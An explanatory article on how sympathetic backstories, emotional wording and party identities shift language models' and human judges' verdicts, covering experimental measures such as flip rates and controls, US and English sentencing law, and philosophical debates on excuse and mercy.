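# How sympathetic storytelling shifts language models' judgments of blame and guilt

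## What is being measured, and how

Large language models are programs that generate text in reply to a written request, or prompt. People describe quarrels to them and ask who was in the wrong, and researchers ask them to act as jurors, judges or loan officers. The model has only the written account, and whoever writes it chooses how to tell it. Sympathetic framing means telling a case in a way meant to raise compassion for one party, through that person's past, the identities of the parties, or emotional wording. Psychologists have long studied its effect on human judges and jurors, and newer experiments test for the same effect in language models.

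Take an invented theft, told three ways:

- Bare facts: "Dana, who is 34, sat down in a café beside a chair with a coat over its back. While the coat's owner was at the counter, Dana took a wallet from the pocket, walked out and spent the £300 inside."
- Hardship backstory: the same text, followed by "Dana grew up in a string of foster homes. She lost her cleaning job in the spring, and her landlord had given her until Friday to pay two months' rent."
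- Emotional wording: "This is a heartbreaking story. Dana, only 34, sat down in a café beside a chair with a coat over its back. While the coat's owner was at the counter, poor Dana took a wallet from the pocket, walked out and spent every last penny of the £300 inside."

### Guilt, punishment and blame

Whether Dana committed theft is a question of guilt, the legal finding that the prosecution has proved every element of an offence. In England and Wales, section 1 of the *Theft Act 1968* defines theft as dishonestly appropriating property belonging to another with the intention of permanently depriving the other of it. On an ordinary reading, foster homes and a rent deadline remove none of these elements, so the answer should be the same for all three versions.

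How severely a court should punish Dana is a separate question from whether she is guilty. Under the Sentencing Council's *Theft from the person*, a guideline that covers most thefts other than shoplifting, the court first grades culpability and harm. An unplanned theft of less than £500 with little further harm falls in the lowest category, where the starting point is a fine of about one week's income. The court then adjusts for aggravating and mitigating factors. A mitigating factor is a fact that supports a lighter sentence or less blame without showing that the act did not happen. Under the Sentencing Council's *M18 Deprived* (2024), a deprived background can be a mitigating factor, so the second version may justify a lighter sentence than the first without changing whether Dana is guilty.

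Blame is a judgment about whether a person is at fault for what they did, and how much. People can blame someone who has broken no law and never been to court, and they disagree about which factors should count. Somebody could find Dana plainly guilty, think her less at fault than a well-paid thief, and still want her to pay the full fine.

Experiments differ in which of these questions they ask a model, and a result for one may not hold for the others. Some ask for a guilty or not guilty verdict, and some for a prison term. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) had models judge quarrels that people had posted on the forum Reddit by choosing one of five options: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or no verdict.

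### Information and feeling

Experimenters vary the backstory, the wording, and the identity of the parties. Dana's case shows the first two. To vary identity, an experimenter might make the coat's owner an 80-year-old widow or a banker, or give Dana a different age, race or name.

The main difficulty is that most sympathetic details also carry relevant information. The rent deadline makes a reader feel for Dana, but it is also evidence about why she took the money, and perhaps about whether she would do it again. If a model recommends a lighter sentence for the second version, that change alone doesn't show whether compassionate language biased the model or the model correctly applied a mitigating factor.

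Changing the victim's identity raises the same problem less obviously. In the theft guideline, deliberately targeting a vulnerable victim puts the thief in the highest culpability band. A reader might reasonably suspect that Dana picked the widow for her frailty, though the story doesn't say so. Replacing the banker with the widow can therefore change what readers infer about the offence as well as their sympathy. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, explain that an experiment isolates one attribute only if its versions leave readers with the same beliefs about everything else in the background. In their example, describing a country as "a democracy" or "not a democracy" also changes where readers think it is. Similarly, *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) points out that employers may infer social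 class from race on a CV.

Description invariance is the principle that two texts stating the same facts should lead to the same verdict. Many decision researchers treat it as beyond dispute, but McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, dispute it on two grounds. First, a speaker's choice between equivalent wordings can be informative. People are more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it was recently full, so a listener can learn more from the phrase than the water level. Second, a person's values may not settle every comparison. When neither of two options is better, a person can choose one under one description and the other under another without making a wrong choice.

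Both points carry some weight for stories about wrongdoing, but how much depends on the question. A narrator who calls Dana's story heartbreaking may know something to her credit. That is a weak reason to shorten her sentence and no reason to acquit her, because the stated facts already meet every element of theft. McKenzie and colleagues themselves set a similar condition: the circumstances that lead a speaker to choose a wording must also justify the listener's response to it. Their second point applies much better to a quarrel between flatmates, where two verdicts may be equally defensible, than to a case covered by a clear rule.

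The kind of change an experimenter makes therefore matters a great deal. A content-preserving rewrite aims to keep every morally relevant fact and change only the presentation, for instance by turning a first-person account into a third-person one. An added cue is a new sentence that may bring new evidence with it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva use both kinds, and in one of their cues the narrator admits "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way". A model that blames the narrator more after reading that sentence could be responding sensibly to evidence of a pattern of behaviour. A shift after a content-preserving rewrite is harder to justify, provided the rewrite did preserve the content. Writers can easily add facts by accident. If the third version of Dana's story had said that she took the wallet "with trembling hands", it would have added a fact about her state of mind.

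Experimenters have two partial remedies. They can state the same background facts in every version ("Dana has no previous convictions"), though this settles only the details they mention. They can also run what Dafoe and colleagues call a placebo test, which asks about something the change should not affect. If a model rates Dana as more likely to have planned the theft when the owner is a widow than when he is a banker, the two versions implied different facts, and the experimenter cannot attribute a difference in verdicts to sympathy alone.

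### Some terms for the models

A base model is trained on a very large body of writing, and only to continue text. An instruction-tuned model is trained further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. A reasoning model is trained to write out a long line of thought before it answers. Step-by-step prompting (also called "chain-of-thought" prompting) gets something similar from a model without that training by asking it to set out its reasoning first. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, such as "You are a juror in a criminal trial", and is separate from the user's message. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each next word.

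### Counting changed verdicts

Because of that randomness, a model can convict Dana on one run and acquit her on the next, even though the text is identical. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) documents that setting the temperature to zero reduces this variation but does not always remove it. Any count of changed verdicts therefore needs a baseline that measures how often the verdict changes when the text stays the same.

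Suppose a researcher has 100 theft cases. She puts the bare version of each to a model twice, and six verdicts differ between the two rounds. The noise floor is 6%. She then compares the bare versions with the hardship versions, and 14 verdicts differ, which gives a flip rate of 14%. The story's own effect is somewhere in the gap between 6 and 14. (Subtracting gives only a rough figure, since a chance flip and a story-driven flip can land on the same case and cancel.)

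Researchers compute these quantities in different ways, and the choice of method changes the numbers considerably. Suppose a model answers "guilty" on a case nine times in ten, whatever the wording. Two separate calls will disagree 18% of the time, and three calls will fail to be unanimous 27% of the time. One call will differ from the majority of three others about 12% of the time, and two majorities of three will differ about 5% of the time. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva use the share of cases without unanimity over three runs as their noise floor, and count a flip when one run on the altered text differs from the majority of three runs on the original. In this example, their method would give a noise floor of 27% and a flip rate of 12%, even though wording has no effect. Their standard is therefore strict, and a flip rate somewhat below the noise floor could still include a small real effect.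 *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026; LLM stands for large language model) compares majorities of three with majorities of three, which reduces the effect of randomness, so flip rates from the two designs aren't directly comparable.

Repeated calls also measure only how consistently a model answers these particular questions, and results might differ on a new set of cases. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) therefore uses its repeated identical questions as a reference scale and claims no statistical guarantee from them.

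A model that gives the same verdict whenever a question is repeated may still change its verdict when the story is reworded. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, illustrate this with two imaginary judges, applied here to Dana's case. One convicts her half the time on every version of the story. The other always convicts on half of the versions and always acquits on the rest. Both have a conviction rate of 50%, but only the second judge's verdict depends on the wording, and repeating the same question would never reveal that. Lowering the temperature can increase this dependence. In a simple mathematical model of the kind they use, suppose the chance of "guilty" at temperature 1 is 60% under one wording and 40% under another. At temperature 0.2, those chances become about 88% and 12%, so repeated answers agree much more often, but the gap between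 the two wordings is wider.

A flip rate also doesn't measure the direction of the changes. Suppose the model convicted in 70 of the 100 bare cases. If 11 of the 14 flips go from guilty to not guilty and three go the other way, convictions fall to 62, a drift of eight points toward leniency. If the flips split seven and seven, convictions stay at 70 and the drift is zero. In the second case, the model's verdicts are unstable, but the story has not made it more lenient on average. With 14 flips in 100 cases, the usual 95% margin of error on the drift is about seven points either way, so even the eight-point drift is barely distinguishable from chance.

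### Two controls

A hardship story makes the prompt longer, and the extra length alone might change a model's verdict. A neutral control tests for this by replacing the story with a passage of about the same length on an irrelevant subject. If a paragraph about the café's garden changes 12 verdicts and the hardship paragraph changes 14, hardship explains very little of the effect.

Conversely, a model might never change its answer because it largely ignores the details of a case. To check for this, researchers use a positive control, changing a decisive fact to see whether the verdict changes too. In Dana's case, the wallet could turn out to be her own, which the coat's owner had picked up by mistake. The property would then not belong to another person, and the verdict should become not guilty. If a model still convicted in 40 out of 100 such cases, its unchanged verdicts after a sad story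 would not be good evidence that it resists sympathy.

In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) combine both controls in a set of decisions that follow explicit rules. In one, a homeowner applies to refinance a mortgage. The lender requires a score of at least 680 on FICO, an American measure of creditworthiness, and the applicant has 672, so the correct decision is to refuse. One version adds a vivid account of housing insecurity and personal danger. A second adds a passage on a neutral topic, such as a botanical garden, whose length is within 10% of the first. A third raises the score to 700, which should turn the refusal into an approval. They measure drift between the hardship and neutral versions, which takes length out of the comparison, and report the flip rate separately. They count drift within three percentage points in either direction as practically zero. Showing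 that drift falls within this margin is more demanding than failing to find a difference, which can happen simply because an experiment is too small.

### Effect sizes

To compare results across studies with different scales, researchers convert them to effect sizes. For scores such as months in prison, they use Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread within each version. If a backstory lowers the average sentence from 12 months to 10 and the pooled standard deviation is 5 months, d is 0.4.

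For percentages, such as conviction rates, the counterpart is Cohen's h:

h = 2·arcsin(√p₁) − 2·arcsin(√p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two proportions, and the angles are in radians. For 55% against 50%, the two terms are about 1.671 and 1.571, so h is about 0.10. Reversing the order only makes the sign negative. The arcsine gives more weight to differences near the ends of the scale, where a change of a few points is a larger relative change. For example, a five-point rise from 1% to 6% gives an h of about 0.29.

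Under the convention in psychologist Jacob Cohen's *A power primer* (1992), 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large for both d and h. Cohen advised researchers to prefer values from experience in their own field where they have them, and a "small" shift in conviction rates could still affect whether many people go to prison. Because h compares only the two overall rates, it misses flips that cancel out, so the model whose 14 flips split seven and seven has an h of zero.

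## When law and ethics let sympathy count

An effect size measures how much a detail changed a set of verdicts, but not whether it should have. That is a question of law and moral philosophy, and the answer depends on the decision being made. For example, having been beaten as a child is rarely a defence to murder, but an American court must let jurors consider it when they decide whether to impose a death sentence.

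### Guilt and sentence

Pity for the accused doesn't disprove any element of an offence, but some facts about a person's situation can affect whether they are guilty. Someone who stole because a man held a gun to her head may have the defence of duress, and someone too mentally ill to know what he was doing may have the defence of insanity. Most hardship falls well short of either defence. It is then an extra-legal factor in deciding guilt, meaning a feature of the case that the governing law does not allow to affect the decision.

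Judges also try to limit how evidence affects jurors' feelings. Under Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. The committee that drafted the rule defined unfair prejudice as a tendency to suggest a decision on an improper basis, commonly an emotional one.

Sentencing is much more open. A US federal statute lets courts receive any information about a convicted person's background, character and conduct when deciding the sentence.

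Jurors have sometimes let their views on the sentence affect their verdict. Three justices described this history in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976). Early American law made death the automatic sentence for murder, and jurors who thought a guilty defendant should live often refused to convict him. In 1949, a North Carolina commission still reported such verdicts and asked the state to give juries a choice of sentence. So if the law doesn't allow mercy at sentencing, sympathy may distort the finding of guilt instead.

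### A troubled upbringing

The law at issue in *Woodson* made death the only sentence for first-degree murder. James Woodson had waited in a car with a rifle while another man shot and killed a shop cashier. According to the prosecution's own evidence, the gunman had hit Woodson and threatened to kill him to make him come along, but this could not affect his sentence. The Court struck down the law under the Eighth Amendment, which forbids cruel and unusual punishments. The three justices objected that the law excluded from consideration any "compassionate or mitigating factors stemming from the diverse frailties of humankind".

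Two years later, in *Lockett v. Ohio* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a law that recognised only three mitigating factors: the victim's own part in bringing about the crime, duress or strong provocation, and mental illness or deficiency. Sandra Lockett had sat in the getaway car during a robbery in which a companion killed the shopkeeper. Her minor role and good prospects of reform fitted none of the three factors, so the judge sentenced her to death. Chief Justice Burger, writing for the largest group of justices, concluded that the sentencer must be free to consider anything about the defendant's character, record or offence that the defence offers as a reason for a lesser sentence. He limited this rule to capital cases. In other cases, he wrote, legislatures have chosen to fit sentences to the individual, but the Constitution does not require it.

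In *Eddings v. Oklahoma* (1982), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule from *Lockett* to childhood hardship. Monty Lee Eddings was 16 when he shot and killed a highway patrolman who had stopped his car. Witnesses at his sentencing said that his mother had left him unsupervised, his father had beaten him, and he was seriously emotionally disturbed. The trial judge gave great weight to his age but said the law did not let him consider Eddings's "violent background". The state appeal court agreed, reasoning that his family history helped explain the killing but did not excuse it.

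The Supreme Court set aside the death sentence by five votes to four. Both lower courts had treated Eddings's childhood as irrelevant because it gave him no defence to the charge, so they had used a test of guilt to decide punishment. Justice Powell wrote that a sentencer may give a bad childhood little weight but may not refuse to consider it. He added that nothing in the evidence suggested that Eddings was not responsible for the murder. A backstory can therefore support a lighter sentence without excusing the crime.

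Burger, dissenting, thought the trial judge might well have weighed Eddings's childhood and found it insufficient. He also scorned a psychiatrist who had said, after a one-hour interview, that Eddings had been "preordained" to kill since his parents divorced when he was five. But the majority's argument doesn't depend on that testimony, because neglect and violence could make Eddings less to blame without making the murder inevitable.

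### Sympathy with a basis in the evidence

These rulings ensure that a jury can consider the defendant's story, but they do not settle whether jurors may act on the feelings it evokes.

In *California v. Brown* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court considered an instruction that jurors "must not be swayed by mere sentiment, conjecture, sympathy, passion, prejudice" or public feeling. Albert Brown had raped and murdered a 15-year-old girl. At the penalty stage, he called 13 witnesses over three days, told the jury he was ashamed of his past crimes, and asked for mercy. Chief Justice Rehnquist, writing for a five-justice majority, upheld the instruction. He argued that a reasonable juror would take "mere sympathy" to mean sympathy with no basis in the evidence, because otherwise the three days of testimony would have been a charade.

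Justice O'Connor agreed, citing a long-held American belief that people whose crimes stem from a disadvantaged background, or from emotional and mental problems, may be less culpable than people with no such excuse. The sentence should therefore be a "reasoned moral response" to the defendant's background, character and crime. On this view, a sad childhood matters because it may make the defendant less blameworthy, and a juror's pity is not a separate reason for leniency.

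Justice Brennan replied that the defence introduces a sad childhood precisely to arouse compassion, and that jurors told to avoid sympathy would think they had to disregard that evidence. He also argued that if the word "mere" separates sympathy rooted in the evidence from sympathy that is not, it must do the same for prejudice, which appears in the same list, and no evidence could make prejudice proper. O'Connor herself conceded that such instructions might lead jurors to ignore mitigating evidence altogether.

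In *Saffle v. Parks* (1990), jurors received a stricter instruction to avoid "any influence of sympathy", without the word "mere". Robyn Parks had shot a petrol station attendant, and his lawyer asked the jury for kindness in view of his youth, race, schooling and broken home. The U.S. Supreme Court did not rule directly on the instruction because Parks brought his challenge after his ordinary appeals were over. Prisoners generally cannot rely on a new constitutional rule at that stage, and the majority held that Parks was asking for one. But Justice Kennedy distinguished rules about what jurors may consider from rules about how they consider it. He wrote that a juror's sympathy probably depends more on the juror's own emotions than on the facts of the case, and he doubted that the Constitution gives a defendant any right to benefit from it.

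O'Connor's principle is the most useful part of these opinions for judging experiments, but it is hard to apply when an observer sees only the juror's vote. A juror who spares Parks because of his broken home may have concluded that he was less culpable or may simply have felt sorry for him, and the vote would be the same either way.

### The victim's story

Prosecutors can tell sympathetic stories too. *Booth v. Maryland*, decided by the U.S. Supreme Court in 1987, concerned the murder of Irvin and Rose Bronstein, a couple in their seventies, during a robbery. At sentencing, the jury heard a victim impact statement, a report on what the crime had done to the family. It described a marriage of 53 years, a funeral with record attendance, and a son who could no longer sleep. The Court held, five to four, that the jury should not have heard the statement.

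Justice Powell's central premise was that a death sentence must depend on the defendant's blameworthiness. Killers often know nothing of their victims' families, so the extent of the grief may have no connection with anything they chose. Some victims leave no relatives, and some relatives express their grief less well than others, but Powell thought a defendant's life should not depend on either. He was also troubled by the implication that killing an admired person deserves more punishment than killing someone of doubtful reputation.

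Four years later, in *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed its position. Pervis Payne had stabbed to death Charisse Christopher and her two-year-old daughter, and had badly wounded her three-year-old son, Nicholas. At sentencing, the boy's grandmother said that he cried for his mother and sister and did not understand why they never came home. Chief Justice Rehnquist rejected the premise that only blameworthiness matters. Courts have always punished partly for harm, such as the harm the grandmother described. For example, a robber who shoots and kills a guard may face execution, but he may not if his gun misfires, although his moral guilt is the same.

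Rehnquist also argued that it was unfair to keep the victims faceless when Payne's parents, his girlfriend and a psychologist had praised him at length. He answered the concern that victim impact evidence ranks victims by their worth by saying that states generally use it to show that each victim was a unique individual, not to compare victims. The ruling permits such evidence but does not require it. It also left in place *Booth*'s ban on relatives' opinions about the crime, the defendant and the proper sentence, as the Court confirmed in *Bosse v. Oklahoma* (2016).

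The legal scholar Susan Bandes attacked the decision in *Empathy, Narrative, and Victim Impact Statements* (1996). She thought courts could not exclude emotion, but she argued that stories arouse different emotions and that each emotion suits only some decisions. In her view, victim impact statements tend to arouse a desire for vengeance, which makes it harder for jurors to take in the defendant's story. They also encourage jurors to value lives unequally, because people feel most for victims who resemble them or whose relatives speak well. Rehnquist's reply about uniqueness doesn't really answer this, because it describes the purpose of the evidence rather than its effect on jurors. His argument from harm is stronger, since a court that ignores a bereaved child's suffering leaves out a real consequence of the crime. But that argument is a much better reason to tell the jury that Nicholas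 lost his mother and sister than to tell them how admirable the two were.

*Payne* also set an outer limit. Evidence so unduly prejudicial that it makes a trial fundamentally unfair violates the constitutional guarantee of due process. That limit became important in *Andrew v. White* (2025), a case about hostile storytelling. An Oklahoma jury had convicted Brenda Andrew of murdering her husband and sentenced her to death. Dixon (2025) recounts in *Case Summary* that her boyfriend confessed to the killing but denied that she was involved. According to a passage of the ruling reproduced in *SCOTUS Reverses Denial of Capital Habeas Relief* (2025), prosecutors spent significant time on her sex life and her failings as a mother and wife, and the state later conceded that much of this was irrelevant.

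A federal appeals court had turned Andrew down because it thought no Supreme Court ruling clearly protected her from such evidence. According to SCOTUSblog's *Andrew v. White*, the justices held by seven to two that the protection was already clearly established, and sent the case back without deciding whether her trial had been unfair. The case still shows why an experiment should test hostile details as well as sympathetic ones, since a story about a bad wife is no better proof of murder than a story about a sad childhood is of innocence.

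### Ordinary sentencing in two countries

Few defendants face execution, so the rules for ordinary crimes affect more people. In US federal courts, judges use the sentencing guidelines to calculate a recommended range of imprisonment. For many years, a policy statement in the guidelines ruled out a disadvantaged upbringing as a ground for a "departure", a sentence outside the range under the guidelines' own rules. After *United States v. Booker* (2005) made the guidelines advisory, judges could avoid this restriction by going below the range under a separate statute, which requires them to consider the defendant's "history and characteristics".

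Amendments in force since 1 November 2025 removed most departures, along with the statement on upbringing. The judge now calculates the guideline range, then weighs the factors in the statute. Congress still requires the guidelines themselves to be neutral on race, sex, national origin, creed and socioeconomic status. A federal judge may therefore take a deprived childhood into account, but has very little guidance on how.

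In England and Wales, the Sentencing Council's guidance on a difficult or deprived background, which allowed for a lighter sentence in Dana's case, lists examples such as early neglect or abuse, time in care, poverty and insecure housing. Under the guidance, these may matter because they can affect both the offender's responsibility for the offence and the impact of the sentence on the offender. The second reason is unrelated to blame. Someone in insecure housing may lose her only home if she goes to prison, and a court can take that into account even if it thinks her fully at fault.

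The guidance doesn't set a fixed sentence reduction, and a court may decide that a particular background deserves none. So test designers shouldn't mark a language model wrong based only on whether it shortens a defendant's sentence after reading about their deprived childhood. They also have to specify which country's rules apply.

### Excuses, exemptions and Robert Harris

The law mostly assumes that a bad childhood can reduce blame. Philosophers have tried to explain why it would.

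P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) is the usual starting point. Strawson holds that resentment, and its impersonal counterpart, indignation, are responses to the ill will or indifference that someone's conduct shows, and that we hold these attitudes only towards people from whom we can reasonably demand some regard. Facts can therefore undercut blame by showing either that the conduct showed no ill will or indifference, or that we can't reasonably demand such regard from the person. Later writers call the first kind excuses and the second exemptions.

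An excuse, such as "she didn't realise" or "he was pushed", shows that the act didn't express the attitude it seemed to. The person remains an ordinary member of the moral community. An exemption shows that the ordinary demand doesn't apply to this person, or not at present, as with a small child or someone with severe delusions. We then tend to take what Strawson calls the objective attitude, and think about managing or treating the person instead of resenting them.

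Dana's rent deadline works a little like an excuse. Her theft still shows disregard for the coat's owner, but probably less than a theft for fun would. The foster homes would matter only if they showed that she lacked some capacity other adults have, and nothing in the story suggests that.

A critic might say that Strawson describes our habits without justifying them, and doesn't explain why upbringing, which shapes everyone, should exempt only a few. Strawson answers that exemptions depend on whether a person is capable of ordinary relationships. Even if every act has a cause, it doesn't follow that every adult is incapable of such relationships. He also thought that people could not give up resentment entirely, whatever theory they accepted, though this is more a claim about psychology than a defence of blame.

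Gary Watson tested the theory on a real case in *Responsibility and the Limits of Evil* (1987). In 1978 Robert Harris killed two 16-year-old boys in California, then ate their unfinished hamburgers. Watson first quotes a newspaper's account of the killings, and the reader feels revulsion. He then quotes its account of Harris's life, in which his father beat him, his mother came to reject him, and other inmates raped him in a youth detention centre. Most readers then feel sympathy as well as revulsion.

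Neither of Strawson's categories quite explains the change. Harris's childhood doesn't excuse him, because it explains his malice without showing that he had none. An exemption fits poorly too, since he seems to have understood what morality demanded and rejected it. Watson suggests two other sources of the reader's unease. Harris's hatred looks like an intelligible response to how people had treated him, and readers may suspect that they would have turned out much the same in his place, which makes it harder to condemn him as his superiors. Sympathy for the boy and outrage at the man both seem to fit the facts, and Watson doesn't resolve the conflict between them.

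The standard reply is that many abused children never hurt anyone. That is true, and it counts against the idea that abuse made Harris kill, but it counts less against the thought about luck, because whatever protected the others may also have been luck. A better reply is that the thought about luck is more about whoever is judging Harris than about Harris himself. It gives them a reason for humility, but it doesn't show that he had any less control when he fired.

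### Mercy

In *Equity and Mercy* (1993), Martha Nussbaum defends close attention to an offender's story. She draws on Seneca's advice to judges and on Aristotle's idea of equity, which corrects a general rule in cases its makers did not foresee. She argues, roughly, that general rules describe acts but omit most of the circumstances that led to them. Ordinary lives contain obstacles to acting well, many of them outside a person's control. A judge who follows the offender's life in detail, as a reader follows a character in a novel, will see those obstacles and often find a reason to soften the punishment. The judge still finds the offender at fault, and considers mercy afterwards, when deciding how to respond.

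Jeffrie Murphy had already posed a difficulty for such views in *Forgiveness and Mercy* (1988), a book written with Jean Hampton. If the story shows that the offender deserves less punishment, reducing it is simply justice. If it doesn't, a judge who reduces the punishment anyway departs from justice and treats this offender better than others who deserve the same. Much of what Nussbaum describes falls under the first possibility, because a fuller story often reveals facts about what an offender deserves that a short one omits. She can accept this with little damage to her view. Murphy's challenge still has force against leniency towards someone who deserves the full penalty.

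There is also the practical objection that a judge who responds to well-told stories may reward good storytelling, since not every defendant has a lawyer with the time and skill to assemble a life history. Powell had the same worry about grieving families in *Booth*. Nussbaum's view can accommodate this objection if the judge responds to the obstacles the defendant faced, which a clumsy account may also contain.

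### A "rotten social background" defence

Everything so far concerns lighter punishment or milder blame. Some American lawyers have wanted to go further and let extreme deprivation defeat a conviction.

The phrase "rotten social background" comes from *United States v. Alexander* (1973). Murdock, a Black man who had grown up in poverty in Los Angeles, shot dead two white Marines in a Washington restaurant after, on his account, one of them used a racial insult. His lawyer argued that his "rotten social background" had left him unable to control his reaction, but the trial judge told the jurors to disregard that background. The appeal court affirmed the convictions. Judge David Bazelon dissented, and he developed his position in *The Morality of the Criminal Law* (1976). He argued that a community may condemn someone only if that person had a meaningful choice. He also argued that deprivation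 can damage the capacity to choose as badly as mental illness does, so jurors should hear about it and decide whether they can justly hold the defendant responsible.

Richard Delgado took up the idea in *"Rotten Social Background"* (1985) and sketched several possible defences. One covered people whose surroundings had left them prone to involuntary rage. Another covered people so isolated from mainstream society that they had never absorbed its norms. A third argument, which depended little on the defendant's mind, was that a society that has helped create the conditions for a crime may lack the standing to condemn the person who committed it.

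Stephen Morse answered Bazelon in *The Twilight of Welfare Criminology* (1976) and pursued the argument for decades. He argues that every act has causes, so if having a cause were an excuse, nobody would be responsible for anything. In his view, people should be excused only if their capacity to reason was seriously defective or they faced a choice so hard that we could not fairly expect them to obey the law. He accepts that poverty makes obeying the law harder for some people, but most poor people obey it, and he thinks it is insulting to them for a defence to treat them as incapable.

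Morse seems right that causation alone can't excuse. The best reply is that difficulty comes in degrees. If a gunman's threat can excuse a theft, a lesser but constant pressure ought to reduce the thief's responsibility somewhat, even if it never removes it. Morse later moved part of the way towards this view. *Diminished Rationality, Diminished Responsibility* (2003) proposed a verdict of partial responsibility for defendants whose capacity for rational thought was substantially impaired, whatever the cause. Deprivation could then reduce a defendant's responsibility through its effects on their mind.

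Morse's objection does not apply to Delgado's argument about standing, which makes no claim about incapacity. But the victims of crime are often poor too, and a state that has failed the offender still owes those victims protection. Its failure therefore seems a better reason to moderate punishment than to acquit. Courts have almost never accepted a "rotten social background" as a complete defence.

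### Four questions to ask of a detail

The cases and arguments suggest four questions that a reader can put to any sympathetic detail before deciding whether a verdict should change:

1. Does it change what probably happened? If so, it can affect every decision, including guilt.
2. Does it change what the person could control, what they knew, or why they acted? If so, it usually affects blame. It affects guilt only if the law makes that mental state part of the offence or part of a defence.
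3. Could it properly affect punishment or mercy, but not guilt? The answer depends on the jurisdiction and sometimes on a contested view of what punishment is for.
4. Does it change only how the reader feels? Then it should change nothing.

The answer to more than one of the first three questions can be yes for the same detail. A quarrel between flatmates doesn't involve sentencing, so the third question rarely arises and the second matters most.

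**Childhood abuse** seldom changes which account of events is most likely. It can if the accused killed the abuser and claims self-defence, because the earlier violence is evidence of what she had reason to fear. It may also be relevant to self-control or motive, though a general reference to a hard childhood is weak evidence of either. Eddings's case had a more specific connection between home and crime, because just after the shooting he reportedly said he would rather have shot an officer than go back to where he lived. Under the capital cases and the English guidance, abuse can count at sentencing even without such a connection.

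**Remorse** comes after the act, so it can't alter what the person controlled or knew at the time. Expressing it may provide evidence of what happened, sometimes against the defendant, since "I'm sorry I took it" is a confession. Remorse belongs mainly in sentencing. Courts in England and Wales may reduce a sentence for remorse if satisfied that it is genuine, and the Sentencing Council warns them that nervousness, a learning disability or a mental disorder can affect how someone expresses it. A fluent apology and a mumbled one may therefore deserve the same credit. If a model gives more credit to the fluent one, it is probably responding to the delivery, unless that apology also reports something concrete, such as repaying the money.

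**A victim's good character** is the most disputed of the four. It can be evidence of what happened if the defendant says the victim attacked first, because a peaceful person is less likely to have done so. It bears on blame if the defendant chose the victim because of it, for example because he knew she was trusting. Otherwise it cannot help to prove guilt, and whether it may affect punishment depends on whether one follows *Booth* or *Payne*. Even under *Payne*'s reasoning, only the loss that the crime caused counts. Punishing a defendant more harshly because the victim was popular would value victims unequally, which Bandes objects to and Rehnquist disclaimed.

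**Vivid adjectives** usually fail the first three questions. Calling Dana "poor Dana" or her theft "heartless" adds no event, state of mind or consequence. McKenzie and colleagues' work on framing suggests that a narrator's choice of words may hint at an unstated fact, but a court should want the fact itself. Some adjectives do report facts about a victim, as "frail" does and "lovely" does not. Sometimes an adjective is also the legal test. Oklahoma law made a murder more serious if it was "especially heinous, atrocious, or cruel", so the jury or judge had to decide whether those words were true. One practical check is to delete the adjective and see whether a fact is lost. If "brutal" stood for 41 knife thrusts, the account should give that number.

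## What moves human judges and jurors

Judges generally say they can keep sympathy for a defendant out of their reading of the law. At her 2010 Senate confirmation hearing, Elena Kagan, now a U.S. Supreme Court justice, described judging as "law all the way down". Some researchers have tested this claim with invented cases, and others have looked for signs of sympathy and bias in the records of real ones.

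### Judges and close questions of law

*Heart Versus Head* (Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie, 2015) reported the first experiments on whether feelings about the parties sway real judges. Between 2008 and 2013, the researchers gave about 1,800 American and Canadian judges invented cases at training events. Each case had at least two versions, and each judge received one at random without knowing that others existed. The last column of the table below gives the gap between versions and, for rulings, Cohen's h.

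| Question for the judge | Sympathetic version | Unsympathetic version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is pasting a fake visa into a real passport forgery of an identity card? | Father paying for his daughter's liver transplant: 44% said yes | Man working for a drug cartel: 60% said yes | 16 points (h = 0.33) |
| Does a doctor's affidavit obtained after arrest excuse marijuana possession? | Accountant, 55, dying of bone cancer: 84% dismissed the charge | Unemployed 19-year-old with mild seizures: 54% dismissed it | 30 points (h = 0.67) |
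| Is a jail's policy of strip-searching every arrestee unlawful? | Student arrested at a protest: 84% ruled for her | Armed robber: 50% ruled for him | 34 points (h = 0.74) |
| Should bankruptcy cancel a credit card debt that may be fraudulent? | Trip to care for a sick mother: 52% said yes | Spring break holiday: 32% said yes | 20 points (h = 0.42) |
| Should the court admit drugs found after a disputed drug test? | Marijuana: 44% said yes | Heroin: 55% said yes | 11 points (h = 0.21) |
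| How much should a polluter pay in punitive damages? | Polluter from the judge's state: median $1 million | Polluter from another state: median $1.5 million | $500,000 |

Both men in the immigration case had used a forged visa to enter the country. Their reasons for entering are not an element of the offence, so the statute should cover both of them or neither. Federal judges also chose a sentence, where motive may properly count, and they gave the father about two and a half months less, whichever way they had read the statute. Although they could have expressed all their sympathy through the sentence, 63% of them found forgery against the cartel's man and 49% against the father. With fewer than 100 federal judges, that gap could be due to chance, but the similar gap among all 491 judges who ruled on the case almost certainly isn't.

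Wistrich and colleagues infer from the 16-point gap that most judges would have treated the two men alike, but the design can't establish that because each judge saw only one version. The gap measures only the net shift in rulings, and the number of judges who would have changed their ruling could be larger.

The strip-search case also included a possible remedy, in which some judges read that the plaintiff was suing on behalf of everyone arrested, not just herself. The legal question was the same, but support for the student fell from 84% to 65%, while support for the robber stayed at about half. Perhaps the reminder of other arrestees led judges to picture people more like the robber. The evidence that the group lawsuit narrowed the gap is borderline (p = 0.07), so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

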